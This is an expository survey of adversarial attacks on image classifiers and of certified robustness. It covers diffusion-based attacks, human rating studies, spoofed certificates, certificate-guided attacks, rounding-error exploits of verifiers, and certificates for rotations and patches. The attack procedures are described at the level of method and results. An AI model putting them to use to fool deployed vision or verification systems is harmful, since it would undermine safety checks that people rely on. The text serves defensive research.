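Giving more weight to fooling the classifier makes an attack succeed more often, but also makes it more likely to change the picture into something else. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an attack that pursues both fooling the classifier and resembling the original photograph at once tends to sacrifice the resemblance as a shortcut. Their method, APA, first adjusts the diffusion model until it reliably reproduces the photograph, and only then searches for changes that fool a classifier.

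The attacker also needs to know which direction to nudge in. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) computes it from the target network's gradients. Its images fooled an undefended ResNet-50 97.6% of the time. The same images fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.8% for images made with projected gradient descent.

An attacker without the target's parameters can use a substitute network, as APA does, or query the target and watch how its output probabilities change. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, with about 720 queries per image. The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against eleven ordinary networks and four adversarially trained ones. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack. The last column gives FID, which compares a set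 of images with a reference set using overall statistics of a neural network's representations of them. Lower FID is better.

| Attack | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks | FID (ordinary networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 83.2% | 57.8 |
| ACA (2023), with a substitute | 38.6% | 35.4% | 64.8 |
| APA, with a substitute | 17.7% | 16.5% | 72.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, with queries | 12.1% | 9.6% | 59.6 |
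| The same, steered towards the runner-up class | 6.1% | 5.5% | 67.4 |

The last row shows the trade-off again. At each step, this version steers the diffusion model to add features of the class that the classifier ranks second. It fooled the networks more often but produced worse images, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such steering can change what a picture shows. If it makes a cat look half like a dog, a classifier that labels the image "dog" has not clearly made a mistake.

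Adversarial training gave almost no protection in these tests, but the four defended networks were old and had been trained only against weak, one-step attacks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the study by Fazlija and colleagues held up better. An attack called DiffAttack changed 45.2% of the network's previously correct answers, ACA changed 42.8% and AdvPP only 8.1%, although the researchers aimed all three attacks directly at this network. Neither study tested a certified classifier, so Song's MNIST experiments are still the more direct evidence on certified classifiers.

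### Which successes count?

Without a norm limit, researchers cannot assume that the true label has stayed the same, so they have to ask people. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that researchers used the term "unrestricted adversarial example" loosely, and proposed a definition for altered photographs. The original must have exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The altered version must then meet three conditions:

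1. The label that people most often give it is the same as for the original.
2. The classifier gives it a different label.
3. People's average rating of how real such images look differs from their average for the originals by at most a tolerance Δ.

The definition leaves out images made from scratch, such as Song's, because they have no original. It is also stricter than the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest. A photograph of a bird with an obvious colour filter would count in the contest if all the judges still saw a bird, but the definition's third condition would rule it out.

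The study tested the third condition. Volunteers first had to pass a colour-vision test and tell edited pictures from unedited ones in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 original photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real), not necessarily seeing both versions of any picture. Six further images served as attention checks. Those who completed the study gave 17,300 ratings of original photographs and 17,300 of altered ones.

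Most experiments look for a difference between two groups, and a failure to find one does not show that the groups are alike. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the ratings give good evidence that the two averages are within 0.2 points of each other. They chose 0.2 because average ratings of the originals varied by about that much between random groups of 50 people. None of the three diffusion attacks came close:

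| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, originals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

AdvPP's images looked the most natural, but they fooled the network least often. People who rated them also became less sure about the real photographs and took about five minutes longer to finish the study. The simple hue and saturation shift from 2018 had a gap of 1.98, smaller than DiffAttack's, so newer attacks were not always harder to notice.

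These ratings don't show how many of the altered images would count in a contest like Brown's, because nobody asked the volunteers to name the object. ACA's images are especially doubtful, because Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly.

An attack's reported success rate can be far too high if nobody checks that people still recognise the original object. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label on 80% of photographs, but people no longer recognise the original object in a quarter of those. The true success rate is then 60%.

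Automatic measures of image quality are a poor substitute for human ratings. Natural Color Fool had the best Fréchet distance, the type of measure to which FID belongs, of the six attacks in the study, and AdvPP had the worst. The volunteers rated them in the opposite order. Part of this reversal is probably a statistical artefact, since Fréchet distances tend to be too high for small sets of images, and AdvPP had only about 240 successes, compared with 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. But measures that compare each altered image with its original did little better. The best of the 15 that the researchers tried rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings. The good FID scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments are therefore weak evidence that people would find the images natural, and no evidence that people would still see the original object.

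GPT-4o was also unreliable at judging the diffusion attacks. It rated 89% of DiffAttack's images as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Using GPT-4o to rate every image from one attack would cost at most about $5, whereas a study with 50 people costs about £215. Most researchers who publish such attacks could afford the human study, and they could ask the same people to name the object.

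## Can a certificate accompany a wrong label, or be false?

An attacker can submit an image that receives a wrong label and a valid certificate for that label. Such a certificate is called spoofed. A certificate can also be false, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. An adversarial example may then exist inside the ball that the certificate covers.

### Pushing an image deep into the wrong class

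An attacker can get a larger spoofed radius by changing the image more. The four-pixel classifier labels an image "bright" if its values add up to more than 2, so an image with a sum of 1.90 is "dark", with a certified l-infinity radius of 0.025. Brightening every pixel by 0.03 changes the label, but the new radius is only 0.005. Brightening every pixel by 0.20 instead raises the sum to 2.70 and the radius to 0.175, seven times the original.

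Most attacks are designed to keep the perturbation small, so they stop just past the boundary between classes, where certified radii are small. An attacker who wants a large certified radius has to move the image further past the boundary. If the original image has a certified radius r and the altered image has a certified radius R for another label, the balls of those radii around the two images cannot overlap, because a point in both would have two labels. The perturbation must therefore have a size of at least r + R. In the example, the perturbation's size of 0.20 is exactly this minimum, 0.025 + 0.175.

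Attackers can often use such large perturbations because, as with the shifted edge, a change with a large norm isn't always noticeable. A darkening that varies gradually across a photograph looks like a shadow, even if its l2 norm is far above the usual certified radii.

The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues searches for changes of this kind. For a chosen wrong label, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

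L(x + δ, wrong label) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · Dissim(δ).

The loss L is low when the classifier confidently gives the wrong label, and the λs set the weights of three penalties. C grows with the average change in each colour channel, which prevents drastic changes in overall brightness or colour. TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, which keeps it smooth. Dissim grows when the red, green and blue values change by different amounts, so the attack mostly lightens or darkens pixels without altering their hue.

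Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages L over 400 noisy copies of the image, which pushes the whole cloud of copies into the wrong class. One version of the attack found a certified wrong label for every image on which the classifier had not abstained. A version restricted to grey perturbations succeeded on 98.5%. The certificates were often stronger than those of the untouched images:

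| Images | Noise σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The attack did worse on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, perhaps because the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each image, whereas they tried all nine on CIFAR-10.

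Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, this time searching for images whose guaranteed bounds supported the wrong label. On average, attacked images received a certified wrong label more often than natural images received a certified correct one:

| l-infinity radius | Networks | Natural images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
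|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

(These shares follow from the paper's table of results; its text states only the one for attacked images at 2/255, about 15%.) When the attack was designed only to produce a wrong label, not a certificate, its failure rate rose by roughly half. At 8/255 that would leave almost no spoofed certificates, so ordinary adversarial examples are a much smaller problem here than images designed to be certified.

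### Smaller changes, confined to the object

Shadow Attack perturbations on ImageNet can have an l2 size of about 13. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues asked whether smaller perturbations would work. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier.

GhostCert first makes a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's decision. A separate model, the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into segments along its natural outlines. The attack selects the segments that overlap most with the salient areas, such as a dog's head. It then runs projected gradient descent on noisy copies of the image, changing only those segments. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and the noise level.

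Vo and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each model and noise level. They allowed l2 changes of 2 to 10 and attacked three smoothed defences: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three such networks, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer. With σ = 0.25, GhostCert changed the ensemble's label on nearly every image, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at 40%. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. DensePure was the most resistant, but GhostCert still succeeded against it on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the noise level and the size of the change.

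In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of size 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4. Against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, however, GhostCert's spoofed radii were smaller than the original ones, and against DensePure they were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. The success rates for untargeted attacks count every wrong label, including those with a tiny radius.

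An attacker who cannot get a wrong label certified may still be able to stop the system from answering. With σ = 0.5 and a change of size 2, 84% of GhostCert's targeted attacks made the smoothed ResNet-50 abstain.

In a user study, people saw images from GhostCert and the Shadow Attack and chose the more natural one. They preferred GhostCert's in 74% of cases when its changes had size 2 and in 58% to 69% when the changes were larger. This shows that GhostCert's images look more natural than the Shadow Attack's, but not that people would mistake them for unaltered photographs. The equivalence test that Fazlija and colleagues used for unrestricted attacks would be a better check of that.

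### Using certificates to guide an attack

Certificates can also help an attacker find a small perturbation. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, describe an attack with two stages:

1. The attacker computes the certificate at the current image. No adversarial example lies inside that ball, so the next step goes just beyond its edge, in the direction that most reduces the lead of the winning class. The attacker repeats this until the label changes.
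2. The attacker now has a misclassified image with a certificate of its own. Every point in its ball has the same wrong label, so the attacker can move almost a full radius back towards the original without losing the wrong label. Repeating this shrinks the perturbation.

The first stage saves time because the attacker doesn't search areas where success is impossible. The second uses the guarantee for a wrong label to find a smaller attack that is certain to work.

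The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD) on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5:

| Images | Success, certificate-guided | Success, PGD | Median l2 size, certificate-guided | Median l2 size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On ImageNet the new attack was also about eleven times as fast, but the difference in size is harder to interpret. The medians cover only successful attacks, so the attack with more failures may have missed the images that need large changes. At σ = 1.0 the new attack's success rate on ImageNet fell to 52%, compared with 91% for PGD. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are better evidence because the success rates are nearly equal, but the improvement is only about 10%.

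None of these attacks disproved a certificate by changing the label within the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, the median perturbation from the certificate-guided attack was still 56% to 127% larger than the certified radius, depending on the dataset.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates secret. Operators should also keep the vote shares secret, because anyone who knows them and the noise level can calculate the radius. The attack outperforms others even with a rough guess at the noise level. Secrecy can only help against attackers who lack the model, because a white-box attacker can compute every certificate.

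### Do certificates add any security?

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue more broadly from such attacks that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the current label is right, and the operator of a deployed system does not know whether it is. Researchers often leave out this condition when they describe certificates.

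The paper then states as a theorem that the existence of a certificate does not by itself show whether anyone has attacked the image. Its example is a classifier that gives every image the same label.

According to the paper, no theory supports the heuristic that attacked images tend to lie near a boundary and so have smaller certificates. The Shadow Attack results are consistent with this. Its images had smaller radii than natural ones on ImageNet at high noise levels, but larger ones on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. But a missing certificate is still a weak sign of an attack, because at 8/255 SortNet correctly labels at least 14% of clean CIFAR-10 images without certifying them.

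The remaining premises concern how people respond to certificates. Attackers can use published certificates as a guide, and operators who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other protections.

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that certificates add no security. Protection against small changes does not require anyone to detect them. If an attacker alters ImageNet test photographs by an l2 distance of less than 0.5, the smoothed classifier of Carlini's group will still classify at least 71% of them correctly, apart from sampling errors, even if nobody finds out which ones the attacker altered. The paper grants that such small attacks do not change the prediction. It correctly adds that the prediction may still be wrong, but in that case the classifier would have been wrong without the attack too.

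The theorem shows that both clean and attacked images can receive certificates, but not that they receive them equally often. A certificate could therefore be useful statistical evidence as long as attackers ignore it. Once they aim for certificates, as Ghiasi's and Vo's groups did, that evidence becomes unreliable. A test on labelled images would also easily expose the constant classifier, which is rarely correct.

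The conclusion is much stronger for attackers who can make large changes. Against them, a certificate guarantees only that the change was at least r + R in size, and GhostCert can make such a change look different from what people expect. An operator who treats the radius as a confidence score would be worse off than one who ignores it, because an attacker can deliberately raise it.

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that any improvement in robustness makes a model more secure, even if it is incomplete. They accept this but think the word "guarantee" will probably make users complacent. The second is that certificates are still a research topic for technical users, who can be expected to understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that people without this knowledge will increasingly rely on such systems. Both replies are predictions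 about how people behave, and the paper calls for research on how the wording of a guarantee affects users' expectations. Until someone does that research, "security theater" is a reasonable warning about how companies might use certificates, but it does not describe what the proofs achieve.

### When rounding makes a certificate false

Everything so far assumes that the certificate is true. The proofs behind it use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations matters. In double precision, (1 + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷ is 0, because rounding removes the 1, but 1 + (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) is 1.

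A verifier often rearranges a network's arithmetic to save time, so its rounding errors can differ from those of the running network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to craft networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. This matters to anyone who relies on verification when accepting a network from an outside supplier.

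Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can sometimes exploit rounding in an honestly trained network. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, in three steps:

1. They dimmed a photograph until the verifier only just certified it. Dimming it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would have lost the certificate.
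2. They used the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin was smallest.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to pixel values near that point and kept the changes that lowered the margin, until the running network gave another label.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five common ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found adversarial examples inside the certified ball in 82 of 320 cases. They found them in 32 of 64 cases with a fast algorithm that has larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 with the most resistant method. The same certificate for the same network could therefore be true with one piece of software and false with another.

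Methods with looser bounds have some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because the slack in its bounds was much larger than the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN when they designed the network themselves. They gave one class a fixed score of 0.0000001 and built the rest of the network so that the other class's score should have been exactly zero, but rounding raised it above 0.0000001.

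In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein attacked unaltered test images. Their method finds the direction in which the label changes soonest, moves the image almost exactly the certified distance that way, and then tries neighboring floating-point values for the pixel changes. In one MNIST example, with brightness measured from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed size of the successful attack was 333.6087764918924.

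Computing the size of the perturbation also involves rounding, so the researchers used two tests. The lenient test used ordinary arithmetic, and the strict one used a guaranteed upper bound on the size. For simple linear classifiers trained to distinguish two digits, the highest success rate was 23.24% in the lenient test and 0.16% in the strict one.

They tested neural networks only with the lenient method. On a very small network, the verifier β-CROWN certified robustness at the size of 53 of 2,078 successful attacks (2.6%). On an ordinary small network, a verifier that uses the same type of solver as MIPVerify certified robustness at the size of 15.83% of the attacks. The results for linear classifiers suggest that many of these perturbations were actually very slightly larger than the certified radius, in which case they did not violate the certificate.

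The results for randomized smoothing are even harder to attribute to rounding. The attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of images with 100 votes per prediction, but on no more than 4.79% with 10,000. Rounding errors should not depend so heavily on the number of votes. The attacker had 1,000 attempts per image, and with only 100 votes some attempts probably succeeded by chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of rounding from those of the sampling error the method permits.

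### False certificates for smoothed classifiers

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a much clearer failure of smoothing. Their smallest example has one pixel and the base classifier

F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255.

With exact numbers the equation is always true. In floating-point arithmetic it is true for almost every noisy copy of a, because adding noise to a has already rounded the result in a compatible way, but it is true for only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel. The smoothed classifier therefore labels a as 1 and black as 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, although black is only 0.82 away.

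Smoothing relies on nearby images being able to produce the same noisy copies, so that the votes for one image carry information about the other. Rounding leaves traces in the last digits that can reveal which image the noise was added to. These traces usually reveal little in a single pixel, but they add up over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Voráček and Hein estimate that for some pairs of images that differ by at most 2/255 in any value, a noisy copy of one has about a two in ten million chance of also being a possible copy of the other.

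Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that recognises noisy copies of chosen test images. They sorted CIFAR-10's classes into two groups and took 1,000 test images. The classifier had 100% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company with access to the test set could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network and pass an official robustness test. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

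A network is unlikely to behave like this by accident. The same researchers found no substantial errors when they recalculated the certificates of ordinary smoothed classifiers, so published smoothing results are probably about right.

### Sound arithmetic

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius may not correct for rounding error, because nobody knows in general how large the margin must be. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000 when the input values were in the billions. Images do not have such large values, but a maliciously designed network could produce very large numbers internally.

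For smoothing, Voráček and Hein remove the problem by drawing each noisy pixel directly as a whole number instead of adding floating-point noise to it. They calculate the probability of each possible number beforehand, to as many digits as necessary, and use random integers to choose among the numbers. Noisy copies of different images then overlap as the theory requires. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6 and no longer reaches the black pixel.

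The repair barely changes certified accuracy, and it adds little time if the operator reuses one set of noise for all images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy differed from that of the standard procedure by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius tested. With reused noise, certification time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds on ImageNet, but an unlucky draw could affect many certificates at once. Drawing fresh noise for each image raises the times to 32 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 129 seconds on ImageNet.

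Verifiers can use rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces numbers with ranges, as interval bound propagation does, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The exact result must lie within the range, so the lower bound on the radius is safe to report. When Jin and colleagues used this method for random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% in the lenient test to zero. They left applying it to neural network verifiers for later work, but some verifiers already track rounding in a similar way. Voráček and Hein expect the errors to be tiny and easy to track for Lipschitz networks, because such networks cannot magnify them much.

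A verifier's bounds have to cover the software and hardware that run the network as well as the verifier's own rounding. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip can invalidate a guarantee that was sound for the original set-up. They recommend stating, for every verifier, which implementations its results cover. Networks that compute only with whole numbers or other coarsely spaced values avoid the problem, but researchers have done much less work on training and verifying them.

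In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used robustness certificates. Three years later, the position paper still described the available code as far from ready for practical use. It recommends following the example of OpenDP, an open-source data privacy project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs.

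## Can certificates cover rotations, colour changes and other transformations?

A certificate can cover any set of changed images, not just a norm ball, if the set is described precisely enough to compute with. For rotation, the description is a formula that turns an angle into a new image, plus a range of angles. Nobody has such a formula for a change of weather or a turn of the head, so researchers try to learn one from examples. The guarantee then applies to real changes only as far as the learned formula reproduces them accurately.

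### Rotation, with two lines around each pixel

Rotation has a single parameter, the angle, but testing a grid of angles proves nothing about the angles in between. The brightness of each pixel also varies irregularly with the angle. As in a warp, each pixel of the rotated image is computed by interpolation, as a weighted average of four pixels of the original, and which four are used changes as the angle grows.

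Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose each of these curves between two straight lines. Their system, DeepG, finds the lower line in three steps. The numbers are for one pixel of an MNIST digit, rotated by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees (0.79 radians):

1. Calculate the brightness at a few sampled angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that fits most closely beneath these five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
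2. Find out how far the line could rise above the true curve between the samples. A limit on how fast the brightness can change with the angle makes this search reliable. Here the answer is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lower the line by 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

The lines for all pixels depend on the same φ, so a verifier can account for how the pixels change together. Interval bounds lose this information because they let each pixel take its darkest or brightest value independently. For MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, interval bounds certified none of the correctly classified images, while DeepG certified 77%. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, or 62.5% of all images.

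The region between the lines also contains images that are not rotations, which affect the network like pixel noise. This may be why training makes such a difference to how many images can be certified. In the MNIST experiment with shifts, DeepG certified 12% of images for an ordinary network, 46.5% for one trained on shifted digits, and 77% for one that also had l-infinity adversarial training.

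DeepG is slow, taking 40 minutes per image when Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran it on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees in *Certified geometric robustness*. Their version, Super-DeepG, certified the same 65% of images in 7.6 seconds each, or 1.9 seconds with fewer samples. They proved that the best line in step 1 always touches at least one sampled point. Super-DeepG can therefore use a short formula to try each point in turn, for all pixels at once, while DeepG runs a general optimiser pixel by pixel. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on an older, ordinary processor.

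*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight line with a bent one that follows the curve more closely. When each bound had to cover 6 degrees of rotation on MNIST, bent lines certified 91% of images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. But Super-DeepG is fast enough to split the range into 1-degree pieces, and it then certifies 98% of images at 0.4 seconds per image.

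Super-DeepG also works on somewhat larger networks. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network that had no special training for rotation. Some of the researchers work at Airbus and want to verify systems that detect runways during landing. So far the method handles only classifying images, not locating objects in them.

### Adding noise to the angle or the brightness

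*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses randomized smoothing but adds the noise to the transformation's parameter rather than to the pixels. For brightness changes, the classifier labels many copies of the image, each brightened or darkened by a random amount, and returns the most common label. An attacker who brightens the image by b shifts those random amounts by b. The usual smoothing argument then applies in one dimension, and the certified change in brightness is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

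With σ = 0.4 and 90% of the vote, this comes to 0.51, about half the range from black to white. On a 224 by 224 colour image, such a change has an l2 size of about 199, while standard smoothing on ImageNet certified l2 radii of up to 3. The certificate can cover such a large change because it ignores the other 150,527 dimensions, along which this attacker cannot change the image.

The argument requires that two changes in a row amount to a single change of the same kind. Li, Weber and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. Brightness shifts qualify because they add up. So do shifts of the picture by whole pixels, if a mirror image fills the gap, and Gaussian blurs, if one measures their strength by the squared width of the blur. Since blurring has only positive strengths, random strengths from an exponential distribution give larger certified radii than Gaussian ones. If their average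 is 10, a blur of strength α cannot change the label as long as

p_A > 1 − ½ · exp(−α/10).

For a strength of 36, the largest in the ImageNet experiments, the winning class needs 98.6% of the vote.

A certificate for a transformation covers an altered image only if the alteration follows the transformation's formula exactly. For example, the formula for brightness allows pixel values above white, but image files cut those values off, so a brightness certificate does not strictly cover a picture whose highlights have been cut off.

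Rotation is not resolvable. Two rotations of 15 degrees interpolate twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation of 30 degrees. Li, Weber and colleagues call rotation and scaling differentially resolvable, which means that a resolvable change, here the addition of pixel values, can make up the difference between any two rotated versions. For these transformations they go back to adding noise to the pixels:

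1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
2. Certify an ordinary l2 ball around each rotated copy.
3. Prove that every rotation in between falls inside one of these balls.

R is the smallest certified radius among the sampled copies, and M is the largest distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest sampled copy. If M < R, the label is constant over the whole range. A chain of small balls can therefore cover 60 degrees of rotation, although no single ball could contain the whole path.

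The method finds an upper limit for M by taking a second, finer set of angles between each pair of neighbours and bounding how much the distance can grow between these finer angles. The finer set only requires comparing images, without any votes. On CIFAR-10, 556 angles with 200 finer steps each took less than two seconds. With a single set of angles, the classifier would have needed to vote on about 111,000 rotated copies to get an equally good bound.

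The table gives the share of images that were both classified correctly and certified. As in ordinary smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, here 0.1%.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Shift of up to 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 100 (ImageNet) | 80.8% | 50.0% |
| Gaussian blur of strength up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% |
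| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |

The brightness result is a large practical gain, since attacks reduced an undefended ImageNet network to 18.4% accuracy. The gain for rotation is doubtful. The smoothed classifier got only 46.2% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network, because the pixel noise obscures detail. Under the strongest rotation attack in the study, the smoothed classifier scored 37.8% and the undefended network 37.0%. The guarantee also assumes that the system first blackens everything outside a central circle, so that nothing enters or leaves the picture as it turns.

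Later work extended smoothing to transformations with no convenient formula. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies classifiers against zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation, which earlier methods could not do. It certifies fewer images against these than against simple changes such as brightness. *DeformRS* (Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) certifies against fields of pixel displacements, the kind of change that warping attacks use.

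### Patches and moved brightness

A patch attacker may change a few pixels in any way, for example by putting a sticker on an object. The perturbation set contains every image that can be made by replacing the pixels in a square of known maximum size anywhere in the original. These images can be very far from the original in l2 distance, but most of their pixels are unchanged.

Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing (2020) uses the part of the image that the patch leaves untouched. The classifier looks at one vertical band of the image at a time, and each band gets one vote. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands, one starting at each column. If each band is 4 columns wide, a patch 5 columns wide overlaps 8 of them. The attacker can switch at most 8 votes from the leading class to its rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. There are few enough bands to check them all, so unlike ordinary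 smoothing, the method needs no sampling and its certificates have no chance of error. It certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%.

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides any permitted patch. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. After an attacker adds a patch, the label under the mask that hides it stays correct whichever second mask is added, while a wrong label under any other mask changes once the hiding mask is added. PatchCleanser uses this difference to reject wrong labels. It certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. The guarantee requires the defender to know the maximum patch size and the number of patches.

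Levine and Feizi also built certificates for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness an attacker moves and how far. They describe each change as a set of flows between neighbouring pixels. Flows add up, so noise on the flows works much as noise on brightness does. With Laplace noise of scale s, moving the image a distance r changes any class's share of the vote by a factor of at most e^(r/s). The leading class therefore stays ahead as long as

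r < (s/2) · ln(p_A / p_B),

which is 2.3s for a vote of 99% to 1%. Like the Wasserstein attack, the guarantee covers only changes that keep the total brightness the same.

### Sets of changes learned from data

For changes that nobody can write down, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of pictures, such as the same room under two different lamps. They train a generator g that takes the original x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is

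S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

which is a norm ball again, but in the space of z. Defenders can apply adversarial training and randomized smoothing to it, and Wong and Kolter used it to certify a network that divides indoor scenes into objects against changes of lighting.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include the effects of a real lamp. Wong and Kolter therefore measure the error between the set and real altered pictures that were not used in training. They prove that this error shrinks to zero as training approaches a theoretical optimum, but acknowledge that such generators may never reach it. A norm ball has no such error because it contains every small change by definition.

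Mirman and colleagues' ApproxLine (2021) and Yuan and colleagues' GCERT (2023) certify paths through a generative model's outputs. For instance, moving the model's input vector z along a straight line can gradually turn a head in the image, and the certificate covers every image generated along that line.

A path is much easier to check than a ball. Along a straight line, the margin of a ReLU network is made up of straight pieces, so its lowest point is at the end of one of them. For example, a path can fade the image (0.6, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.6). At a fraction t of the way along it, the margin of the two-pixel network from the section on computing certificates is ReLU(0.4 − 0.8t) − 0.05. This margin starts at 0.35 and reaches zero at t = 0.4375, so the label does not change over the first 43% of the path.

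These certificates assume that the generator can produce the attacks that matter. An attacker who can submit any image can use a different generator, a camera or an image editor, and the results will rarely lie exactly on a certified path. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the generator needs enough training images showing the relevant change.

Its own method uses a vision-language model instead of a generator. The model represents pictures and text in the same space, so a written description can stand in for a change to the picture. A formula then gives the interval over which the prediction stays the same. The method assumes that the real change moves the picture's representation in the direction the words suggest.

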